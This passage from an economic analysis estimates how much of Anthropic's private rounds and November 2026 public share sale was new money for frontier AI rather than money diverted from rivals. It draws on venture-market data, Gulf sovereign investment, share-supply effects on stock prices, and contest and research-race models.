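The other developers were smaller but not negligible. xAI raised $10 billion in the same quarter as Anthropic's $13 billion Series F, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025), and another $20 billion in early 2026. After SpaceX bought xAI that winter, investors could no longer fund Grok without also funding SpaceX's rocket business. Rolfes's June 2026 table lists SSI with no revenue and a $32 billion valuation. Selling a tenth of the company at that valuation would have raised $3.2 billion. Laboratories like SSI could have used a few billion of the $80 billion, but only OpenAI and xAI could plausibly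 have used tens of billions.

All of these companies raised larger sums at higher valuations while Anthropic was doing the same, so the money available for frontier AI was probably not a small, fixed pool. Anthropic may still have taken some funding from them, since investor enthusiasm can increase every developer's funding and still leave each with less than it would have raised without the others.

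### When extra money only raises the price

If the institutions had offered OpenAI more money, OpenAI might have sold more shares, or sold the same dollar amount of shares at a higher price.

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found the second effect in venture capital generally. Start-up valuations rose when more money flowed into venture funds, most of all in the states with the most venture activity. Good prospects could cause both, since promising start-ups attract money and are worth more, so the study controlled for each company's characteristics and for stock market prices. It also used flows into buyout funds, which buy mature companies, as a substitute measure, because those flows vary with investors' general appetite for private funds but have little to do with the prospects of young technology companies. The result held. The higher valuations did not appear to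 be related to how well the companies eventually did.

Their data come from the 1980s and 1990s, when a typical round was a tiny fraction of the size of Anthropic's. But the mechanism should be at least as strong at the frontier, where many investors compete for shares in three or four companies. Similarly, PitchBook-NVCA (2026) find that early-stage AI start-ups get far more favourable terms from investors than other start-ups do.

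In OpenAI's March round, smaller investors paid $12 billion for about 1.4 per cent of the company. If extra orders had pushed the price up by 20 per cent, OpenAI would have been valued at about $1,022 billion.

| What OpenAI decides | Share of the company sold | Cash raised | Extra cash for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual terms | 1.4 per cent | $12 billion | None |
| Raise the same sum at the higher price | 1.2 per cent | $12 billion | None |
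| Sell the same share at the higher price | 1.4 per cent | $14.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

In the second row, existing shareholders gain because they keep more of the company, but OpenAI gets no extra money to spend on chips. It also gets none from any orders filled by employees selling their own shares.

So the share of money that reaches a rival is smaller than the share that would have gone looking for one. Let *w* be the share of an investor's money that would have sought a rival's stock, and *f* the fraction of that which the rival would have accepted as additional cash. Then

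*r* = *wf*.

If half the money had chased OpenAI and OpenAI had accepted half of what came, *r* would be 0.25.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* that investors make riskier and more novel investments when money is plentiful. Without Anthropic, some of its $80 billion might therefore have financed a new laboratory founded by people who instead work at Anthropic. Money for such a laboratory would count as diverted, which is a reason not to set *f* too low.

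### The rest of the venture market

Venture funding is not a fixed total, so Anthropic's rounds did not necessarily leave less for other companies. Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025), using data from Crunchbase, put global venture funding at $97 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. AI companies took about 46 per cent, which left some $52 billion for the rest. The total a year earlier was about $70 billion, so funding for other companies also rose unless AI's share was then below roughly a quarter. Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reports that healthcare and biotechnology alone raised $15.8 billion in the quarter.

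Anthropic's $13 billion equals nearly half of the year's increase in the quarterly total. One would expect this if the money came from mutual funds and sovereign funds that had held assets outside the venture market. But the total might have risen without Anthropic. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* that large flows of money into venture capital have causes related to, but distinct from, the economy and the stock market.

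American figures look more lopsided. AI took a record 64 per cent of venture deal value in the same quarter, while venture firms' own fundraising was near its lowest in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). Firms that raise little from their backers have to choose, so a venture fund that invested in Anthropic probably passed over other start-ups, most of them outside frontier AI. The shortage was also uneven. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that funds of at least $500 million held 58.7 per cent of the industry's unspent money in 2025, up from 39.9 per cent ten years earlier, and these were the funds that could afford to invest in Anthropic.

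The totals for 2026 are harder to use. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports American deals worth $267.2 billion in the first quarter, more than twice the previous record. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for $172 billion, or 64 per cent. Yet $110 billion, about two-fifths of the quarter's total, consisted of the pledges to OpenAI from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so the total is little help in judging what venture firms would have done.

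### Gulf money and Amodei's memo

Sovereign funds are a separate case because the states behind them can invest far more than any venture firm and because Anthropic avoided some of them for a time. In 2024 it turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published an internal Slack message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

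Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Gulf, and wrote that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (quoted in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He would have preferred that no AI company take the money, but he thought one company could not stop the "race to the bottom" by abstaining, because companies gained by forming ever closer ties with the region. OpenAI already had Emirati backing for its $500 billion data-centre project. Anthropic would therefore accept investments that were "purely financial" and gave the investor no leverage.

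Amodei admitted that this would enrich dictators. He also saw that the limit might not hold, because an investor who might join the next round already has some influence, and he worried that the largest sums might require other concessions. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo with his earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Amodei expected to be accused of hypocrisy and dismissed this as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who misunderstood the issues.

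The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published a paper on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments in the same month that MGX, which Abu Dhabi's ruling family controls, bought more of the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirates resemble China in using AI for surveillance, and that the investment makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarian AI look like a cynical policy position. The Intercept accepted that the stake was probably small and its influence limited.

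The size of the stake also bears on Amodei's own argument. MGX was in talks to put hundreds of millions of dollars into Series G, according to Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which would have been at most about 3 per cent of the round. Qatar's contributions are unpublished, but with so many other investors Anthropic could almost certainly have raised close to the same amount without either state. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company's largest round from financial investors had brought in $3.5 billion.

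The sovereign funds differ greatly in what they would otherwise have bought. Abu Dhabi created MGX as a dedicated AI investor shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and the fund is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It invested in xAI in 2024 and co-led part of OpenAI's March round. Without Anthropic, most of MGX's money would have stayed in AI, though much of it might have gone into data centres whose tenants include many ordinary businesses.

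Qatar's fund is much broader. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) treats the fund's Series F investment as a step into AI, where Qatar's neighbours were ahead. The fund had helped Elon Musk buy Twitter in 2022, and Mascarenhas and Victor's *Qatar’s Hamas Ties Could Thwart $475 Billion Investing Ambition* describes that deal as a sign that it wanted to be a bigger technology investor. It too had joined the 2024 round of Musk's AI company, xAI. Without Anthropic, the fund could easily have chosen xAI again.

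Singapore's Temasek invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Singapore's other fund, GIC, invested in Anthropic's Series F and then led its Series G with Coatue. GIC (2026) described leading the round as part of its practice of supporting companies as they grow. OpenAI did not name GIC among the investors in its March round. This is modest evidence that GIC chose Anthropic in particular and would not automatically have moved the money to OpenAI.

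### Estimates

As with the other investors, the figures below are judgements about the no-Anthropic case. All of them use *f* = 0.5. OpenAI needed a lot of cash and could have sold more shares, but it was already raising more than $100 billion elsewhere, and some of any extra demand would have raised the share price or gone into shares sold by employees.

| Kind of investor | *w*, would have sought a rival's shares | *r*, would have reached a rival | *o*, outside frontier AI |
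|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firms | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hedge funds | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mutual-fund managers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pension funds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| General sovereign funds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MGX | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Anthropic has not published how much each kind of investor paid. If venture firms and hedge funds supplied two-thirds of the $80 billion, and the others had an average *r* of 0.2, about $21 billion was diverted and $59 billion was new to frontier AI. An error of 0.2 in every *o* would change the amount of new money to either $43 billion or $75 billion. The estimate is most sensitive to *f*. If OpenAI would have accepted all the money offered to it, the diverted amount would double to about $43 billion.

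In the investor-declines case, a Gulf investor's refusal can increase total funding for frontier AI, much as Google's imagined refusal did. Suppose MGX had refused to invest $500 million in Anthropic and a mutual fund had invested it instead. On the shares in the table, MGX would have put $225 million into rivals and the mutual fund would have put $100 million less into them, so frontier AI as a whole would have had $125 million more. Critics of Gulf money might have been right to want Abu Dhabi kept out of Anthropic for other reasons, but on these assumptions its absence would have made the industry slightly larger.

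## The public share sale of November 2026 as a test

Anthropic's earlier investors bought their shares privately, so outsiders could not see what they sold or turned down to pay for them. The public sale in November 2026 provides more evidence. Many of the buyers also owned shares in Nvidia and other listed AI companies, and those shares fell sharply during Anthropic's first two days of trading. If the buyers sold those shares to pay for Anthropic's, the public sale might have left less money for the rest of the industry.

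### The terms

On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The original plan was to sell 825 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, had used their full option to buy another 147 million new shares at the same price, which raised the total to $93.5 billion.

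| Shares | Number | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main offer | 956.4 million | $79.38 billion | Anthropic |
| New shares under the option | 147.0 million | $12.20 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares | 23.6 million | $1.96 billion | The seven founders |
| Total | 1,127.0 million | $93.54 billion | |

Anthropic therefore received about $91.6 billion before fees, in addition to the money from its suppliers' private placement. The earlier total of nearly $246 billion left out the option. Including it, investors had put about $258 billion into the company by the end of November.

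Anthropic could have lost the money from the underwriters' option if its share price had fallen. Underwriters sell the extra shares along with the rest, and if the price then drops below the sale price, they can buy shares back on the market instead of taking new ones from the company. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's shares fell to within 5 cents of $83 on 20 November, but the underwriters had already exercised the option by then.

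### Why buyers might have sold other AI shares

A mutual fund normally keeps nearly all its money invested. If savers are not adding to the fund, a manager who wants $1 billion of Anthropic shares has to sell $1 billion of something else. Other AI shares are the natural candidates, partly because many funds limit how much they hold in one industry. Until November, a fund that wanted a stake in a leading AI developer also had few ways to buy one directly on the stock market, so it might have held Nvidia or Amazon instead. It could now sell those shares to buy Anthropic's.

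Index funds have even less choice. When a company joins the index they follow, they buy its shares and sell a little of everything else. The biggest American companies are mostly technology companies, so index funds would sell many AI shares. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. Intropic presumably meant the shares available for trading, because 30 per cent of all Anthropic's shares would be about four billion, far more than the company and its founders sold.

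Anthropic's employees added to the supply of shares. They could sell about 300 million immediately, worth around $26 billion at the sale price, and about 300 million more become available on 15 December. Buyers need cash for these shares just as they do for new ones.

Many buyers, though, did not need to sell AI shares. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year buying back their own shares, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026), a Reuters report published by Daily Maverick. Investors can use that cash to buy new shares without selling their other holdings. Anthropic's $91.6 billion is less than five weeks of buybacks, although Meta and Alphabet, once among the largest buyers of their own shares, now sell shares themselves.

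The way Anthropic allocated the shares also weakens the argument. More than half went to existing investors, including Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, and venture firms usually own few listed shares to sell. By some estimates, about 60 per cent of the firms that asked for shares received none. Many of the firms that received none were hedge funds and large mutual funds, the investors most likely to have sold Nvidia shares to buy Anthropic's.

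### How new shares can lower the whole market

On the textbook view, a share's price depends on the profits that investors expect from the company, so Anthropic's sale should not affect Nvidia's price unless it changes what investors expect Nvidia to earn. If funds sold Nvidia shares too cheaply, other investors would buy them until the price recovered.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen disputed this in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They argued that demand for shares as a whole responds little to price because many institutions must keep a roughly fixed percentage of their money in shares. They estimated that moving an extra $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5.

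The same mechanism works in reverse when companies issue shares. Imagine that one fund stands for all investors. It holds $80 of shares and $20 of cash, and its rules require it to keep 80 per cent in shares. It spends $1 of its cash on newly issued shares, so it now has $81 of shares and $19 of cash. With that much cash, it should hold only $76 of shares. It tries to sell some, but there is nobody to buy them, so the price falls until all its shares are worth $76. The new shares account for $1 of that, so the old ones have dropped from $80 to $75, or by $5 for each dollar of new stock.

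In general, let the fund keep a proportion *θ* in shares and hold cash *B*. Its shares must then be worth *θB*/(1 − *θ*). If it spends *S* on new shares, their total value has to fall by *θS*/(1 − *θ*), and *S* of what remains is new. The old shares therefore lose

*θS*/(1 − *θ*) + *S* = *S*/(1 − *θ*).

The loss is 5 times *S* when *θ* is 0.8 and 2.5 times *S* when *θ* is 0.6. Real investors have more freedom than this fund, and the example assumes that the company's cash does not return to the stock market.

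Multiplying Anthropic's $91.6 billion by five gives a loss of about $458 billion. Companies in the technology-dominated Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in the week of the listing (Lang and Goldfarb, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street*). So even if the whole effect had fallen on those companies that week, the new shares would explain only about 11 per cent of the loss. Including the shares sold by founders and employees would raise this to about 15 per cent, assuming the sellers kept the proceeds out of the stock market.

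The investment firm GMO expects a larger effect over a longer period. Inker and Pease (2026), in *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, asked whether a growing supply of shares, rather than weaker demand for AI, might end the boom. GMO estimates that the added supply could lower American share prices by 15 to 20 per cent over 30 months, assuming that holders sell about 35 per cent of SpaceX's shares and 40 per cent of Anthropic's. Pease is most worried about the months after the end of lock-ups, the agreements that stop early shareholders from selling for a time after a listing.

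Inker bases his argument partly on history. In *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*, 龙 reports Inker's rule that when newly listed shares equal 1 per cent of the market's value, that year's return is about four percentage points lower than usual. Inker expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to add shares worth 6 to 7.5 per cent of the market's value in about a year, compared with 2.5 to 4 per cent in 1999 and 2000. By his rule, a 6 per cent addition would lower that year's return by about 24 percentage points. GMO's published estimate is lower, probably because many holders will keep their shares and others will sell slowly.

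Inker's four-to-one rule is close to Gabaix and Koijen's estimate of five, but a historical pattern cannot establish that share sales cause prices to fall. Companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high, and high prices often fall whether or not companies issue more. Owen Lamont, who studied the oil companies' budgets in 1997 and now manages investments at Acadian, calls heavy issuance "a symptom of overpricing". He also recalls that companies issued shares for years in the 1990s while the market kept rising.

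American companies have switched from reducing the supply of shares to increasing it. According to Federal Reserve data reported by Daily Maverick, they withdrew $602.9 billion more in shares than they issued in 2023, then issued $612.8 billion more than they withdrew in the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly figure is presumably an annual rate, because it rose by $408 billion from the previous quarter mainly as a result of SpaceX's listing, which raised only $85.7 billion. Even so, GMO's forecast covers several companies and two and a half years, so it is little help in estimating how much Anthropic moved prices in a single week.

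### What happened to AI shares

Prices had started falling six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reaches a record |
| Mid-October | Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, trade below 80 per cent of their face value |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 falls 6.4 per cent |
| 19 November | Anthropic opens at $111.50 and closes at about $97; the Nasdaq Composite falls 2.25 per cent and AMD more than 7 per cent |
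| 20 November | Anthropic closes at $88.91; Nvidia, CoreWeave and AMD each fall by at least 10 per cent |
| 30 November | The S&P 500 is about 8 per cent below its October record, and the Nasdaq Composite about 14 per cent below |

The double-digit falls were reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* (Weinberg). Reports written earlier that day show smaller falls. *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026) reported CoreWeave down 6 per cent in the morning, and Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* reported Nvidia down a little over 3 per cent. Weinberg also reports falls of 5.3 per cent in the Nasdaq Composite and 3.7 per cent in the S&P 500, but doesn't make clear whether these were for Friday or the whole week.

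Traders who spoke to CNBC thought something larger was happening than Anthropic drawing money out of other shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026) quotes JJ Kinahan of the exchange operator Cboe, who saw "a reset of AI in general". He said investors had profited for years by buying technology shares whenever they dipped, but Nvidia's continuing decline had shaken their confidence in that strategy. Another investor blamed the price war between Anthropic and OpenAI for threatening both companies' profits.

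There was much other bad news. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after an espionage scandal there, and investors worried that Nvidia might stop financing other AI companies. On 19 November a short seller, a firm that profits when a share falls, alleged that AMD's software had reached companies on an American blacklist. AMD said it complied with the law. The same day, a congressional committee released documents showing that officials had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, which made stricter export controls seem more likely. Reports that Apple was developing an AI agent also worried investors on the Friday, according to The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026).

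The losses extended beyond the shares that a fund would sell to buy Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) describes falls in Asian markets and cryptocurrencies. CoreWeave's bonds had lost much of their value a month earlier, so investors evidently already doubted that it could repay its debts.

The early start of the decline doesn't entirely rule out displacement. The press described Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus on 30 September, and the S&P 500 reached its record a week later. Some funds may have begun selling in October to have cash ready. But funds that did this and received no Anthropic shares would have had cash to buy AI shares again on 19 and 20 November, yet prices kept falling on those days.

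### OpenAI's race to raise money first

OpenAI provides more direct evidence, because it was trying to raise money at the same time. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* that in October OpenAI was rushing to raise about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion before Anthropic's listing. It met sovereign funds and other large investors in the same week that Anthropic held its own investor day. Some investors thought OpenAI wanted to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic.

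OpenAI had other reasons to hurry. It wanted to attract investors with its rapid growth since releasing GPT-6 Astra, and to finish before they could compare its accounts with Anthropic's. It also had large infrastructure commitments and needed cash in case its own listing slipped again. Still, its haste suggests that people at OpenAI thought the two companies might compete for some of the same money.

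*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 2 November that OpenAI's round was falling short. By the time of Anthropic's listing, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026), and had still not closed the round. An investment of $30 billion would buy about 2.1 per cent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and 2.4 per cent at $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI sold only the original 2.1 per cent at the lower valuation, it would raise about $3.2 billion less.

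Anthropic may have caused part of that reduction, but investors were also becoming less enthusiastic about Anthropic. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq's fall on 5 November. Anthropic's expected price fell further than OpenAI's. It should have held up better if money had simply moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a general loss of confidence in AI probably explains more of OpenAI's difficulty.

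Other AI and infrastructure companies postponed their listings until 2027. They may have wanted to avoid competing with Anthropic for buyers, but few companies want to sell shares in a falling market anyway. Before Anthropic's sale, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* already described new listings as stalled. Business Today reports that OpenAI had also put off its listing, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, attributed the delay to safety concerns.

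### What a proper event study would compare

An event study measures how much a share moved beyond what the wider market would lead one to expect. If a share normally returns *a* + *bM* when the market returns *M*, and on the day in question it returns *R*, its abnormal return is

*R* − *a* − *bM*.

Suppose AMD normally moves 2 per cent for every 1 per cent the market moves, and *a* is zero. The S&P 500 fell 2 per cent on 19 November, so AMD should have fallen 4 per cent. It fell about 7 per cent, so its abnormal return was about −3 per cent. But the short seller's allegations came out that day, so we cannot attribute those three points to Anthropic from this calculation.

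Using more AI companies would help less than it seems, because their shares all fell on the same two days for many of the same reasons. Fifty companies would therefore provide fewer than fifty independent tests. If Anthropic's sale lowered the whole market, subtracting the market's return would also remove part of the effect the study is trying to find.

A better study would compare shares that were similar except for who held them. Some funds received Anthropic shares, while others requested them but got none. If buyers sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic, the AI shares held mainly by the first group should have fallen more in price than similar shares held mainly by the second. Large American investment managers must disclose their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so researchers could begin this comparison in February 2027. They would also need Anthropic's list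 of buyers or a good estimate of it. They could repeat the comparison for SpaceX's listing in June 2026.

| Evidence | Expected if buyers sold AI shares to pay for Anthropic | Expected if investors lost confidence in AI | Known by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own shares | Hold up as money moves into them | Fall with other AI shares | Fell 8.5 per cent on 20 November |
| Timing of the selling | Mostly by 19 November | After bad news | Worse on 20 November |
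| AI companies' bonds | Little change | Fall | CoreWeave's had fallen by mid-October |
| Other shares held by Anthropic's buyers | Fall more than similar shares | No particular difference | No data yet |

Buyers had to pay for their Anthropic shares on 20 November. American share sales take one business day to settle, so a fund that needed the cash that day had to sell other shares by the 19th. The heavier selling on the 20th came too late to provide that cash, although a fund could have paid from its reserves and replenished them afterwards.

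### Lower share prices and less cash for development

Even if funds did sell Nvidia shares to buy Anthropic, Nvidia had as much cash and as many chips and engineers as before. Other investors bought the shares and paid the funds, which passed the money to Anthropic. The $4 trillion fall in the Nasdaq's value was a change in what investors thought companies were worth, and nobody could have spent it on training models.

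A lower share price reduces the money available for AI when a company needs new capital. If Alphabet's share price falls by 10 per cent, it has to issue 11 per cent more shares to raise the same sum, and it might decide to raise less. Companies that rent out AI chips rely heavily on borrowing, and lenders become more cautious when shares in the industry fall. Weinberg reports that analysts expected AI companies to find debt and equity harder to raise after the listing. A company that needs no outside money can ignore its share price for a while, though employees whose stock has lost value may ask for higher pay.

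Without Anthropic, many of the public sale's buyers would have bought existing shares from other investors, which would not have funded any developer. Others could have joined OpenAI's round, invested in a smaller laboratory or bought new shares from Alphabet or Meta. The estimates below treat Anthropic's earlier investors like the venture firms and hedge funds in its private rounds. Those earlier investors accounted for a little over half of the sale, which the table rounds to half.

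| Buyers in the public sale | Amount reaching Anthropic | *r*, rival developers | *o*, outside frontier AI | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investors in Anthropic | $46 billion | 0.3 | 0.7 | $32 billion |
| Everyone else | $46 billion | 0.1 | 0.9 | $41 billion |

These judgements imply that about $18 billion of the $91.6 billion was diverted and $73 billion was new to frontier AI. Shifting every *o* by 0.2 in the same direction, with a maximum of 1, would put the new money at about $55 billion or $87 billion. OpenAI's unfinished round will partly test the estimate. If OpenAI raises the full $30 billion it is seeking, investors would have had to put the $18 billion into OpenAI on top of that amount or into a smaller developer. The estimate of diverted money would then look too high.

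## Whether one more leading developer raises the industry's spending

The estimates so far cover the money that investors put into Anthropic but not induced spending, the company's effect on what others spend. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, named five companies competing at the top of the industry: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Without Anthropic there might have been four, or some other company might have become the fifth.

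### A contest for one prize

The simplest model treats the industry as a contest. Developers spend money to win a prize worth *V*, the extra profit from leading the market, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If one developer spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it keeps spending until *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. With *n* equal developers, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *Y* is *nx*. Each therefore spends

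*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²,

and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. The table uses an invented prize of $1,000 billion. Its last column shows how far *V* would have to fall, when one more developer joins, to leave the total where it was. That fraction is always 1/*n*².

| Developers | Each spends | Together they spend | Fall in *V* that would offset one more developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | 25% |
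| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | 11.1% |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | 6.25% |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | 4% |

A fifth developer raises total spending from $750 billion to $800 billion. But if the extra competition shrinks the prize by more than 6.25 per cent, total spending falls below $750 billion.

The newcomer spends $160 billion, but the industry's total rises by only $50 billion, or 31 cents for each dollar the newcomer spends, because the other four developers each cut their spending by $27.5 billion. If 30 per cent of the newcomer's money came from investors who would otherwise have funded its rivals, that would account for $48 billion of the rivals' $110 billion cut. The remaining $62 billion would be negative induced spending. So a contest among equals can raise the industry's total by less than the new money that investors brought in.

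In this model, however, a company that outspends all its rivals combined spends more when they do. With the same prize, it does best to spend about $216 billion if rivals spend $100 billion and about $237 billion if they spend $150 billion. By contrast, a company whose rivals already outspend it cuts its spending from about $232 billion to $221 billion as their total rises from $400 billion to $450 billion. OpenAI may have been close to outspending all its rivals combined in early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so a credible competitor could have led it to spend more then. By 2026 it had several large rivals, and one more would have done less to raise its spending.

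A developer in this contest might also dislike the race and still refuse to slow down, because it would lose money by slowing down alone. If all five halved their spending, each would save $80 billion and keep the same chance of winning. If only one did, it would save $80 billion but lose $89 billion in expected winnings, because its chance of winning would fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus. On thezvi's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

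This assumes that nobody would have taken Anthropic's place. Suppose instead that each developer must first pay a fixed $30 billion to assemble a team and train a competitive model. After its other spending, a developer in a contest of *n* expects to earn *V*/*n*², which is $40 billion with five developers and about $28 billion with six. The entry cost therefore limits the industry to five developers. If Anthropic had never existed, any company able to take its place could have expected to earn $10 billion after the entry cost, and once one did, the industry would have spent the same total.

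It is hard to say whether such a company existed. Inflection and Mistral had money and experienced researchers. But Amazon had far more money than either and still spent three years producing disappointing models, which suggests that few organisations could have done what Anthropic did. If the chance of a replacement was one half, the expected effect of Anthropic's entry in the four-to-five example drops from $50 billion to $25 billion, ignoring entry costs.

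### Whether peers split investors' money

bhauth expected the opposite of the contest model's result. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a large market, so investors would give it a great deal of money. With several comparable products, investors don't know who will win, and they expect competition to keep profits down whoever does. bhauth contrasted a world in which OpenAI gets *X* billion dollars with one in which OpenAI and Anthropic get *X*/3 each. The total falls by a third.

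In the contest model, when a fifth developer joins four, total spending falls by a third only if competition shrinks the prize, which is the profit at stake, by 37.5 per cent. When a third developer joins two, the prize has to halve to produce the same fall in spending. The model does not apply to bhauth's example, in which one developer becomes two, because a lone contestant wins without spending anything. A real monopolist would still spend on research to attract customers, but it would have less reason to hurry.

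Competition often leads to better products, because a company's incentive to spend depends on how much more it earns when it leads than when it falls behind. A monopolist that would earn $100 billion a year with a new model and $90 billion with its old one gains $10 billion a year from the new model. If it had an equal rival, it might earn $50 billion with the better model and $5 billion without it. The new model would then be worth $45 billion a year to the company, even though its highest possible profit had halved.

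Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this idea on British companies in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). As industries became more competitive, patenting rose and then fell. They attributed the rise to firms of similar ability trying to get ahead of one another, and the fall to laggards who no longer expected to earn much from catching up. On that account, bhauth would be closest to right if Anthropic discouraged developers that were already far behind, and most clearly wrong about Anthropic's effect on OpenAI and Google.

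Investors have done some of what bhauth predicted. 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of OpenAI's backers invested in Anthropic as a hedge and that others privately worried OpenAI was spending cash too quickly for its rate of growth. But investors were not dividing a fixed sum. Weber and Renbarger write that Anthropic's September 2025 round grew from $5 billion to $13 billion and could probably have been larger. AI had also become far more useful since 2024, so rising investment in both companies doesn't show that OpenAI alone would have attracted less.

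### Research races and duplicated costs

In the contest model, spending affects only who wins, but in economists' models of research races it also affects how soon somebody wins. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that each firm pays for all its research at the start. With more rivals, each firm spends less because it is more likely to lose its money, but the discovery still comes sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) changes one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them succeeds. Each firm then spends more when a rival enters, partly because a shorter race means fewer years of paying for research.

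The example below uses a $1 trillion prize for both kinds of race and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. A firm's rate of progress rises with the square root of its spending. The other numbers are chosen so that a race among four firms would last two and a half years on average.

| | Four firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Loury: firms pay at the start** | | |
| Each firm | $80 billion | $69 billion |
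| All firms | $320 billion | $344 billion |
| Average wait | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| **Lee and Wilde: firms pay each year** | | |
| Each firm, per year | $44 billion | $46 billion |
| All firms, per year | $178 billion | $232 billion |
| Average wait | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| All firms, whole race | $444 billion | $454 billion |

When firms pay each year, a fifth firm raises annual spending by 31 per cent but total spending over the whole race by only about 2 per cent. It mostly brings spending forward, so comparing budgets in a single year would greatly overstate how much it adds to the total.

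Frontier AI has features of both models. Developers sign computing contracts that they cannot cancel for years, much like the upfront payment in Loury's model, but they can change salaries and short rentals as the race goes on. Neither model allows for a race that never ends. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Lee and Wilde's firms stop spending when the race finishes, so finishing sooner saves them money, but a company that wins this year's AI race must start spending on the next one almost immediately.

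*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston, 1986) examines whether a market attracts too many firms. A newcomer takes some of its customers from existing firms, so its profit overstates what it adds for society. If every firm must also pay a large fixed cost, more firms enter than would be best. Suppose a model costs $20 billion to develop and can then serve any number of customers. Five developers with identical models would spend $100 billion on work that one could have done for $20 billion.

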